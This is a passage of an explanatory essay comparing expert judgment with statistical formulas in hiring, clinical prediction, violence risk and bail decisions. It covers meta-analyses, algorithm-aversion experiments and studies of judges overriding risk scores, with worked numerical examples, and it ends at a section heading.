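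Suppose half of all applicants would do a job acceptably and a firm hires 30 out of 100. Hiring at random would produce 15 acceptable employees. If scores and performance follow bell curves, hiring by expert judgment with a validity coefficient of 0.28 would produce about 19, and hiring by a formula with a coefficient of 0.44 would produce about 21. A large employer would value about two more acceptable employees in every 30 hired, but a small one might never notice the difference.

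Kuncel and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because they couldn't correct for unreliable measures of performance or for performance being known only for successful applicants. They are right that unreliable measures shrink the gap. If a performance rating has a reliability of 0.60, for example, observed coefficients of 0.25 and 0.30 correspond to true ones of 0.32 and 0.39. Correcting for the missing applicants could widen or narrow the gap. Where the experts' own ratings decided who got in, those ratings vary less among the people admitted, which lowers the experts' coefficient more than the formula's. The Oregon admissions committee, whose coefficient of 0.19 is one of the 25 results, had this disadvantage.

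### What did and didn't change the result

Grove and colleagues hoped to find areas in which experts do better than formulas, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. They came from more than one field, and doctors were no more common in them than other professions.

Experience and years of professional education made little difference to how well experts did against the formula, once the analysis allowed for the difficulty of each study's task. This agrees with the studies of individual clinicians. Kuncel and colleagues found a similar result in hiring, where assessors did worse than a formula even though they knew the job and the organisation.

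Extra information didn't help the experts either, and interviews seem to have made matters worse. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview. An interview could distract people from better evidence, as the Pennsylvania interviewers' ratings suggest. But the studies with interviews may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, so the comparison can't show that the interviews were the cause.

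Among the formulas, weighted sums fitted to outcomes did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. This is consistent with Dawes's finding that equal weights often did better than regression, because he first put the predictors on a common scale. Without that step, a college that adds a test score from 200 to 800 to a grade average from 0 to 4 would give the grades almost no effect on the total.

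Formulas that included patterns did better on average than plain sums. Almost all of this difference came from Goldberg's 1965 study, because it tested so many formulas. Without that study, the advantage was about two percentage points in the hit rate, so the pooled evidence gives little reason to think complicated formulas are worth the extra effort.

Kuncel and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of lens model studies, in which Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts' valid intuition, the term C in the lens equation, was usually zero or very small. Goldberg's typical clinician, with a C of 0.08, was therefore not unusual.

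Ægisdóttir and colleagues found more variation in the formula's advantage than Grove and colleagues did. It depended on what the clinicians were predicting, the setting where the data were collected, the type of formula, and how much information the clinicians and the formula each had. They concluded that counselling psychologists should use formulas under some conditions and could rely on their own judgment under others. The two reviews differ partly in emphasis, since the advantage can vary in size across kinds of prediction without becoming a clear disadvantage.

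### How far the tally can be trusted

The three meta-analyses are not independent, because all three teams looked for comparisons between experts and formulas in much the same literature. Sarbin's counsellors, for example, are in Kuncel's table and also among the studies that Grove and Meehl discuss. The agreement between the meta-analyses shows that three teams with different rules read that literature in a similar way, but it doesn't triple the evidence.

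Grove and colleagues also excluded some ties, because they needed figures for each method and so left out studies that reported only that the two "did not differ significantly". If there were 20 such studies, including them would raise the number of ties from 64 to 84 and lower the formula's share of clear wins from 47% to 41%. But in most of the included studies the expert had more facts than the formula, which should have inflated the number of ties and expert wins.

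Kuncel's analysis includes some comparisons in which the formula and the experts predicted outcomes for different groups of people. A 1957 study of who stayed in college tested the formula on 314 students and the staff on 100. One of the nine results on job performance takes the formula's coefficient from a 2003 review and the experts' from a 1987 review. Grove and colleagues excluded such comparisons. Unpublished studies are another gap, though Kuncel and colleagues seem to expect these to mostly favour the formula.

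Grove and Meehl prefer to explain the eight studies in which experts outperformed actuarial methods by chance and by the experts' extra information. They point out that nobody has clearly replicated such a result. Someone who favours judgment will instead say that experts do better in a few situations.

Chance could easily produce the experts' eight wins in 136 studies. Suppose an expert and a formula are equally good, make unrelated errors, and each predict the same 100 cases. Luck alone would give the expert a clear win about 8% of the time, and the formula would win as often. Luck therefore can't easily explain the formulas' 64 wins. Some of the eight experts may still have had a real information advantage, but only a second study of the same task could show whether they did.

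All three analyses compare the methods by their accuracy over many cases, a measure that some critics think inherently favours formulas. The analyses also do not settle what an institution should do when the two methods tie, as they did in nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled.

### Does a tie favour the formula?

Grove and Meehl argue that a tie in accuracy should count in the formula's favor because the formula usually costs less. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision. If both are equally accurate, the hospital can use the formula and save most of that money or have its staff treat patients instead.

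But Grove and Meehl give an example in which the formula costs more than the expert. In 1996, a commercial computer report on a patient's MMPI results cost about $30. A psychologist earning $30 an hour took 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the same results, which cost $5 to $20. If the two are equally accurate, the psychologist is cheaper. Whether the formula saves money depends on who owns it and on whether the expert has to read the file anyway, for example to plan treatment.

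A formula may also lose accuracy when an institution uses one developed elsewhere. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies around the world, it could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be better. They add that clinicians also bring their rules from elsewhere, since they trained in different places under different supervisors. This is a good answer where the formula has a large lead, but where the original study found a tie, a similar loss would make the formula less accurate than the clinicians.

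Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic check a borrowed formula by having a trainee or clerk record its hits and misses, and the staff's, over a few hundred cases. If the formula does badly, the clinic can build its own, for example by turning its staff's pooled opinions about which facts matter into a fixed rule.

### Diagnosis in medicine

The medical literature is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared doctors' judgment with rules for diagnosing disease. It included only studies that applied both methods to the same patients and checked the diagnoses against an objective test. It concluded that differences between the two methods probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill, and that the better method for a given disease depends on the benefits and harms of true and false positives.

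A difference in thresholds can make one method look better than another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a dangerous blood clot. Under the rule, patients get a scan if there is even a slight suspicion of a clot, while the doctor orders one only when the signs are stronger.

| | Clots found | Clots missed | Unnecessary scans | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 95 | 5 | 450 | 545 |
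| Doctor | 85 | 15 | 243 | 742 |

The doctor and the rule are about equally good at telling patients with a clot from patients without one, if we assume that the strength of suspicion follows a bell curve in each group. But Grove and colleagues would have counted this as a clear win for the doctor, whose hit rate is 74% against the rule's 55%. The hospital could make the rule match the doctor's figures by raising its cut-off, but it probably shouldn't, because missing ten more clots is likely to do more harm than doing 207 extra scans.

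The reverse can also happen, so some of the formulas' wins on hit rates may have come from a better-placed cut-off. Validity coefficients based on a score avoid most of this problem, and the formulas still predicted better in Kuncel's analysis, which used only correlations.

### Predicting violence

A formula can predict better than experts and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, found that formulas had outperformed clinicians at predicting which patients would become violent. One of the best-known formulas, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, correctly identified 73% of the patients who became violent and 63% of those who did not.

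Suppose a hospital uses the formula on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would become violent after discharge. The formula would flag 73 of these and 333 of the others. The hospital would have to detain 406 people to prevent 73 from acting violently, or between five and six for each one (Buchanan gives the figure as five). The number is higher for rarer acts. In one American study, 3.6% of patients committed a serious assault within six months, and at that rate the hospital would have to detain 15 people to prevent one from committing such an assault.

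Buchanan notes that further improvements in the formula would help little when violence is this rare. Accuracy also varied between groups of patients. In studies of the leading instruments since 2000, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a hospital can't assume that the published figure applies to its own patients. These formulas also miss most people who are violent for the first time, because the strongest predictor is past violence.

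Rare events are as hard for clinicians to predict as they are for formulas, which limits what either method can justify. Buchanan thought it reasonable to use the formula's score as a benchmark for reviewing the clinician's assessment.

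## 1986–2018: Why professionals kept using their own judgment

In 1986 Meehl's essay *Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book* looked back on three decades of comparisons. Of nearly 90 studies, hardly half a dozen even weakly favoured the clinician. Meehl wrote that it was "time to draw a practical conclusion", but few of his colleagues did. In 1989 a *Science* article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that the research had had little effect on everyday decisions, least of all in clinical psychology, where the argument had begun. Training programmes in mental health still required an interview for admission.

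### What clinicians said they used

Twenty years later, researchers asked 491 members of the American Psychological Association's clinical division how they made predictions. According to *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), 98% of the 183 who replied combined facts in their heads and 31% used mechanical methods, so at least 29% used both. The survey may overstate the use of mechanical methods if psychologists who cared about the subject were more likely to reply.

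Psychologists who did not use mechanical methods most often said that the methods were conceptually misguided. The researchers also tried to build a formula to predict which psychologists used formulas, but none of its predictors held up in cross-validation. The best indicator of use was how much a psychologist's graduate school had discussed the subject, which helped to explain nearly all the other relationships in the data.

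Psychologists and psychiatrists who testify in court seem more willing to use tools. Neal and Grisso (2014), in *Assessment Practices and Expert Judgment Methods in Forensic Psychology and Psychiatry*, asked 434 of them about their two most recent cases and found that they had used at least one tool in 74% of the evaluations. But "tool" included any test, checklist or rating system, and many forensic checklists only list the factors to consider, leaving the examiner to combine them. Examiners used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which combines the factors by rule, in only 18% of the violence risk assessments.

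Examiners who used any tools used four on average, and the sample as a whole used 286 different tools. Unless a rule combines the results, the examiner's opinion is still a clinical prediction.

The most common reason examiners gave for using no tool was trust in their own clinical judgment. Others said that no suitable tool existed, that the tools took too long, or that nobody had validated them for the person's language or culture. These are reasonable objections to a particular tool. In *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods*, Fokkema, Smits and colleagues (2015) noted that clinicians still did not widely use actuarial methods, and suggested that decision rules might suit clinical work better than the usual linear formulas.

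### Meehl's explanations

Dawes and colleagues summarise the reasons Meehl gave in 1986, which they describe as speculation: some professionals don't know about the research, some have an inflated belief in their own judgment, some feel that statistical prediction threatens their status, and some find it "dehumanized" when applied to a person. The surveys fit some of these reasons, since trust in one's own judgment came first among the forensic examiners. Lack of awareness doesn't fully explain the views of psychologists who call mechanical prediction misguided, since they have heard of it.

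Grove and Meehl thought poor education was the main reason professionals kept using their own judgment. They estimated that no more than about two dozen American psychology departments trained clinicians to insist on scientific proof. They also imagined telling 20 social workers who write reports for court judges that two of them, supervised by a statistician or psychologist, could use a formula to do the work just as well. The other 18 would have an obvious reason to doubt the research. Even people with secure jobs could resent being matched, as senior partners in a law firm would if paralegals could predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they did.

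Clinicians can accept the research and still believe they are exceptions. Grove and Meehl give a hypothetical example in response. If 20 studies tested five clinicians each, and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be better than the formula is claiming to be in the top 1 or 2%. Supporting that claim requires a record of predictions, which few clinicians keep.

They answer the charge of dehumanisation by arguing that the method of reaching a decision need not affect how a doctor talks to the patient. A doctor who chooses penicillin because it cures more people can still be kind, while one who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer puts their own feelings ahead of the patient's health. This argument is convincing for the choice of treatment but less so for parole hearings, where a prisoner may want the board to listen to him whether or not listening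 improves its prediction.

Dawes and colleagues add a reason besides pride, which is that people mistake being able to explain an outcome for being able to predict it. Once we know how someone's life turned out, we can usually find something that explains it. For example, we might say that a parolee went back to crime because he fell in with old friends, without noticing the parolees who met old friends and stayed out of trouble. A formula whose predictions correlate 0.3 with the outcome then looks like a poor substitute for understanding, even if the person who feels they understand would predict less accurately.

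### Reasons that are not mistakes

Even professionals who knew the research and had no vanity would have some reasons for caution. One is that populations change, as the Illinois parole tables showed, so a formula can go out of date. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's experience does too, and that nobody has worked out how quickly formulas do. Dawes and colleagues point out that a statistician can update a formula. Donald Rubin did this in 1980 for 82 law schools that predicted students' grades from college grades and an admission test. He moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools. On new data, these weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights.

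This solves the problem for an institution that keeps records and has someone to analyse them. A small clinic that bought its formula ten years ago and has never checked it has good reason to distrust it, but also to start checking it.

A formula may also predict something other than what the professional needs to know. Clinicians often say that they want to change behaviour and not merely predict it. Grove and Meehl call this a fallacy, because anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. They are right, but a formula that predicts relapse doesn't supply that prediction. Suppose a clinic has one place in a therapy programme and two patients:

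| Patient | Risk of relapse without therapy | Risk with therapy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

The formula ranks A first, but the place would do more good for B. A therapist who chooses B has not overruled the formula, because it doesn't predict who would benefit most. Therapists may not be good at predicting this, though, and their predictions would also have to be tested.

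Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. A psychiatrist who signs a discharge will have to explain it if the patient attacks someone, and "the score was low" may not satisfy an inquiry or the victim's family. Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, found that people saw hiring managers as less responsible for a hiring decision when the managers had used standardised methods. A manager who hires well by formula may therefore get less credit and look dispensable.

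The duty to give reasons is harder to meet with some formulas than with others. A parole board using a simple count can tell a prisoner which factors lowered his score, and he can object if his file is wrong. A board that only has a bad feeling about him can't offer him that. The Goldberg Rule is harder to defend to a patient, because it treats worry as evidence against psychosis, which only makes sense in light of the other scales. An institution that must explain its decisions might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate formula that it can explain.

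### Watching a formula make mistakes

Until the 2010s, most of the debate about resistance to formulas consisted of arguments like these. Researchers then began to test what makes people accept or reject a formula, in experiments that paid volunteers for accurate predictions.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well students would do in business school, using facts from the students' applications. Before the forecasts that would determine their bonus, some participants watched a statistical model make predictions and saw how far off it was. Others made their own predictions, did both, or did neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

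Dietvorst and his colleagues found that participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People's errors were somewhat larger than the model's in the business school task and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. The researchers also found that people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

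If seeing one mistake is enough to put people off a formula, they will eventually reject almost any formula that predicts human behaviour. A formula that is right 70% of the time, like the Goldberg Rule, has an 83% chance of making at least one mistake in five predictions (1 − 0.7⁵). Most people who watched it make those five predictions would therefore give it up, even though it predicts better than they do.

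### People who preferred the algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked lay people to estimate something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

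The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the photograph experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and people's advice 0.30. Participants also preferred the algorithm when forecasting how popular songs would be and how attracted one person would be to another. The team asked other researchers to guess the result, and the other researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

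The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts in their work also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

### Why both results can be true

The experiments put the formula up against different alternatives, and only some of them let people see it fail.

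| Situation | Alternative to the formula | Had they seen it err? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment of 2015, model not shown | Own forecast | No | Most chose the formula |
| Same experiment, model shown | Own forecast | Yes | Most chose themselves |
| 2019, lay people | Advice from other people | No | Formula got more weight |
| 2019, professional forecasters | Own expertise | No | Formula got less weight than from lay people |

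Lay people often trust an algorithm they have no reason to doubt, as they did in both the 2015 and 2019 studies. The two papers also measured different things. A weight of 0.45 is more than people gave to human advice, but it still means that the average participant stayed closer to their first guess than to the algorithm's advice. Someone can appreciate an algorithm in Logg's sense and still refuse to let it make the decision.

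Clinicians work under the conditions in which the experiments found the least trust in formulas. They are experts, the alternative to the formula is their own judgment, and although they seldom learn how their patients fared, they are likely to hear about the one whom the formula classified as safe and who then attacked somebody. But the experiments used short tasks for small sums of money, and most participants were students or people recruited online. Nobody would hold them to account for their decisions, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much of clinicians' resistance comes from responsibility and how much from seeing the formula's mistakes.

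### A little control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 paper by the same team as *Algorithm Aversion*, reported a possible remedy. Participants predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test and chose between their own forecasts and those of a model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

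In a second experiment, participants could adjust the model's forecasts by up to two, five or ten percentiles. About 70% chose the model at every limit, compared with fewer than half when they couldn't change its forecasts. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, however small. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones on average, because more of them used the model.

The cap limits the harm. If nobody can move a forecast by more than two percentiles, no forecast can become more than two percentiles worse, and neither can the average. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. Suppose people miss by 22 points on their own, the formula misses by 18, and the adjusted formula by 19:

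| Policy | Share using the formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the formula as it is or leave it | One-third | 20.7 |
| Adjust it within limits or leave it | Three-quarters | 19.8 |
| Everyone must use the formula as it is | All | 18.0 |

Employers would do best to require the formula if they can. Where professionals can ignore it, as most doctors and psychologists can, a version they can adjust gets closer to the best result.

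Small adjustments don't help in a broken-leg case. A sociologist who knew that Professor X had broken his leg, but could lower the 90% estimate that he would go to the movies by only two points, would still predict that he would go. An institution that caps adjustments therefore needs a separate way to record an exceptional fact and override the formula.

### Hiring with some discretion

Managers have also been reluctant to use standardised hiring methods. *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices* (Nolan and Highhouse, 2014) linked this reluctance to the autonomy managers expected to lose. *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) described a trade-off in which managers prefer hiring procedures that leave them more freedom, but that freedom can make the predictions less valid.

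A manager who chooses the weights before seeing any applicants has real influence over the decision and still treats every applicant alike. This usually loses little accuracy because, as Dawes and Wainer showed, moderate changes in the weights seldom matter much when the predictors correlate positively.

The manager can also rate each applicant overall, with the rating going into the formula at a fixed weight. This is Sawyer's mechanical synthesis. Kuncel and colleagues' averages for job performance were 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the experts. With both scores on the same scale, the validity of the combination depends on how strongly they correlate with each other:

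| Correlation between manager and formula | Manager counts half as much as the formula | Manager counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

If the manager's ratings correlate at 0.5 with the formula's scores, the firm can give the ratings a third of the total weight and lose almost no accuracy. If the correlation is lower because the manager notices things the formula misses, the firm gains accuracy. The manager should therefore rate applicants before seeing their scores.

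## 2017–2026: Court judges, hiring managers and caseworkers who overrule scores

Most institutions that use a formula leave the final decision to staff, such as court judges, hiring managers or caseworkers, who see the score and can overrule it. In the experiments with the Goldberg Rule and the baseball awards, people who could override a rule did worse than the rule alone, but they had little at stake and few facts that the rule left out. Since about 2015, economists and statisticians have used records from courts, companies and a county government to study the results of overrides on the job.

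### Outcomes that nobody sees

These records have a gap, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge releases 50, and ten of those miss a court date or commit a new crime. The other 50 are in jail and cannot do either. The risk of the whole group could be anything from 10% to 60%, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

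| If the 50 detained defendants had gone home | Misconduct among them | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None would have misbehaved | 0 | 10% |
| They would have behaved like the released ones | 10 | 20% |
| The judge had mostly picked out the risky ones | 30 | 40% |
| All would have misbehaved | 50 | 60% |

Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is a recorded outcome, and the problem arises when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way, here for defendants who were released. A formula fitted to those defendants would put everyone's risk at 20%. If the judge detained people because of something the formula can't use, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the third row may be closer to the truth. A court that relied on the formula and released everyone with this score would then see twice as much misconduct as it expected.

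Missing outcomes have been a problem since Burgess's parole table, which covered only men whom a board had released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) accepts the finding of Meehl, Dawes and Grove that formulas predict better than people, but describes missing outcomes as an overlooked challenge in building formulas from such data.

### Lenient judges as a source of outcomes

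Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, so their cases show how such defendants behave after release. Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 15 of them misbehave. The strict judge releases 80, and 12 of them misbehave.

The outcomes of all 90 defendants the lenient judge released are on record, so a researcher can work out what would have happened if a formula had detained the ten with the highest scores. If five of those ten were among the 15 who misbehaved, 80 defendants would have remained free and ten of them would have misbehaved. The formula would have released as many people as the strict judge did, with two fewer cases of misconduct.

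The method slightly favours the formula, because the lenient judge had already detained ten people, possibly based on information the formula didn't have. This bias matters less when the lenient judge detains fewer people.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues used differences in leniency among New York City's bail judges to compare the judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning algorithm. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, lowest first, could reduce misconduct before trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct.

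These figures come from a simulation, which had to assume how detained defendants would have behaved. It also replaced the judges, so it provides no evidence about what happens when a judge sees the prediction and can reject it.

### Volunteers against COMPAS

Kleinberg's result fitted decades of earlier comparisons, but in the same year Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reported that people with little or no criminal justice experience could match COMPAS, widely used commercial software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. Volunteers made the same prediction from descriptions of real defendants, and both they and COMPAS were right about 65% of the time, according to Big Think's *It's pre-crime time again. (See Minority Report.)* Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula using only two facts about each defendant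 did nearly as well as COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results. But algorithms beat the volunteers on three other datasets, by an especially wide margin when the volunteers were not told after each prediction whether they had been right. Algorithms also won when the descriptions contained more risk factors. Court judges and parole boards get no instant feedback and usually have a lot of information, as Science News notes in *AI can predict which criminals may break laws again better than humans*.

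Feedback did not bring Goldberg's trainees up to his rule's accuracy, but it helped these volunteers, probably in part because it taught them the base rate, the share of the whole group who offend again. Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) reports a comparison in which the volunteers were right 60% of the time and the tool 89%. A gap that size can appear when the outcome is rare. Suppose 11 people in 100 offend again. A volunteer who predicts that 45 will, and catches eight of the 11, makes 60 correct predictions. Predicting that nobody will offend again would be right 89 times but identify none of the 11. Lin and colleagues varied the base rate in their experiments because it can affect the comparison this much.

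Dressel and Farid's side contested the new results, according to Scientific American. Both teams found that volunteers and the algorithm tied under the original conditions, so they disagree mostly about which conditions resemble a court. Lin's conditions are closer to a court's in feedback and the length of the file. But volunteers in an experiment are a poor substitute for a judge, who may know from years of local cases roughly how many defendants reoffend.

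### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who saw a score and could override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as earlier arrests and pending charges, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new crime, about 16% of defendants.

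The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, for an overall rate of 18%. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, so the researchers could fairly evaluate their decisions on that outcome.

A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind tests her ability to predict. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead.

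Selective labels made this difficult, since some of those people were in jail and the researchers could not observe what they would have done if released. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants that judge released. They then fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. For the full set of defendants, the estimate was 14.7%.

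The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. For the estimated average over all defendants to be 14.7%, about 9% of the detained defendants would have to have misbehaved if released. As a group, the judges seem to have detained safer people than they released. The 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points, but there is no sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

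The comparison with the tool was just as unflattering:

- About 90% of the judges had more misconduct than the tool would have had at the same release rate.
- About 69% did worse than they would have done by choosing whom to release at random.
- On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. The standard error is about six points, so the true share could plausibly be near zero or above 20%.

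These results depend on the extended lines being roughly right. The researchers also tried curved lines, and a method that extended the data only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases beyond that point. By the second method, at least 87% of the judges did worse than the tool. Without the random assignment of judges, the researchers could only have put the figure somewhere between 0% and 98%. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, so the judges were probably not accepting more of one kind of misconduct to reduce another. Angelova and colleagues published the paper in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 with the same headline figure of 90%.

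Meehl had wanted researchers to follow the same clinicians over time to see whether good ones stayed good. The bail records allowed this for 54 of the judges. Judges whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the tool's in the first half of their cases were, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half. The differences between judges therefore reflected skill as well as luck.

### Showing the score at random

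Researchers can also deal with selective labels by randomising whether the decision-maker sees the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and nine facts about criminal history, scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed rule turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a promise to return). The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge in only a random half.

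| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge disagreed with the formula | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the formula somewhat more often after seeing its recommendation, but imposed cash bail equally often.

Nobody can count the wrong decisions in either group, since that requires knowing how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But randomisation makes it possible to calculate the difference between the groups. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases on each side:

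| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 270 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would commit a crime if they got a signature bond. With the score, ten fewer of them got one, so ten more must have gotten cash bail. By the same reasoning, ten more people who would have stayed out of trouble also got cash bail. The score prevented ten mistakes and caused ten others, so the total didn't change, though we don't know what it is.

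In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found suggestive evidence that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. The later results are also interim, covering 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

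The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but the researchers could still put limits on how well it would have done. When the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge gave one, the outcome was recorded. For the other cases, they calculated the best and worst possible results. Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, it would also have made more wrong decisions overall.

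They then gave the same facts to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and told it to choose between bail and release. They set it to return the same answer each time, so its predictions were mechanical, but nobody had fitted it to outcomes in Dane County. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes.

Finally, they looked for the cases in which the judge should follow the formula. Almost all were extreme cases, in which the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the formula also flagged a risk of violence. Showing the recommendation only in such cases would reduce the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

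### Why the two bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that the formula beat nearly all the judges in one city, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it did worse than the judge in Dane County. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues moved the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations unchanged, and it recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it.

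If 5% of arrestees would commit a violent crime, a formula that imposes cash bail on 36% of arrestees does so unnecessarily for at least 31 of every 100, however well it ranks them by risk. For a judge who imposes cash bail on 25%, the minimum is 20. The Dane County result shows that the recommendation was too strict if imposing bail unnecessarily is as bad as failing to impose it on someone who would commit a violent crime, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky people from safe ones.

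Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how bad they considered each mistake relative to the other. The judge was clearly better than the formula when they treated unnecessary cash bail as at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. Below these levels the data did not show which was better, and the formula was not clearly better at any level.

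The studies also differ in the number of judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge deciding with and without the score. If about one bail judge in ten can beat a formula, the judge in a trial with only one could easily have been a good one or a bad one.

### Recommendations as cover

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The effects can be larger when a score comes with explicit advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges in Kentucky, who got a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) emphasises that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.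 The recommendation must therefore have affected them in some way other than by telling them more about the defendant.

Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can cite the official advice in her defence.

Elections provide more evidence that judges use recommendations to protect themselves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the tool more closely did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

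Judges may also treat the same information differently depending on the defendant. In an experiment that *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* summarises, judges read about a defendant's offence, record and social background, and some of them also saw an estimated risk of reoffending. Here is how likely they were to send the defendant to prison or jail:

| Defendant | Without risk estimate | With risk estimate |
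|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

These were written cases, not real defendants. But if judges override a score more readily for one kind of person, a formula that treats everyone alike can still lead to unequal decisions.

### Managers who made exceptions to a job test

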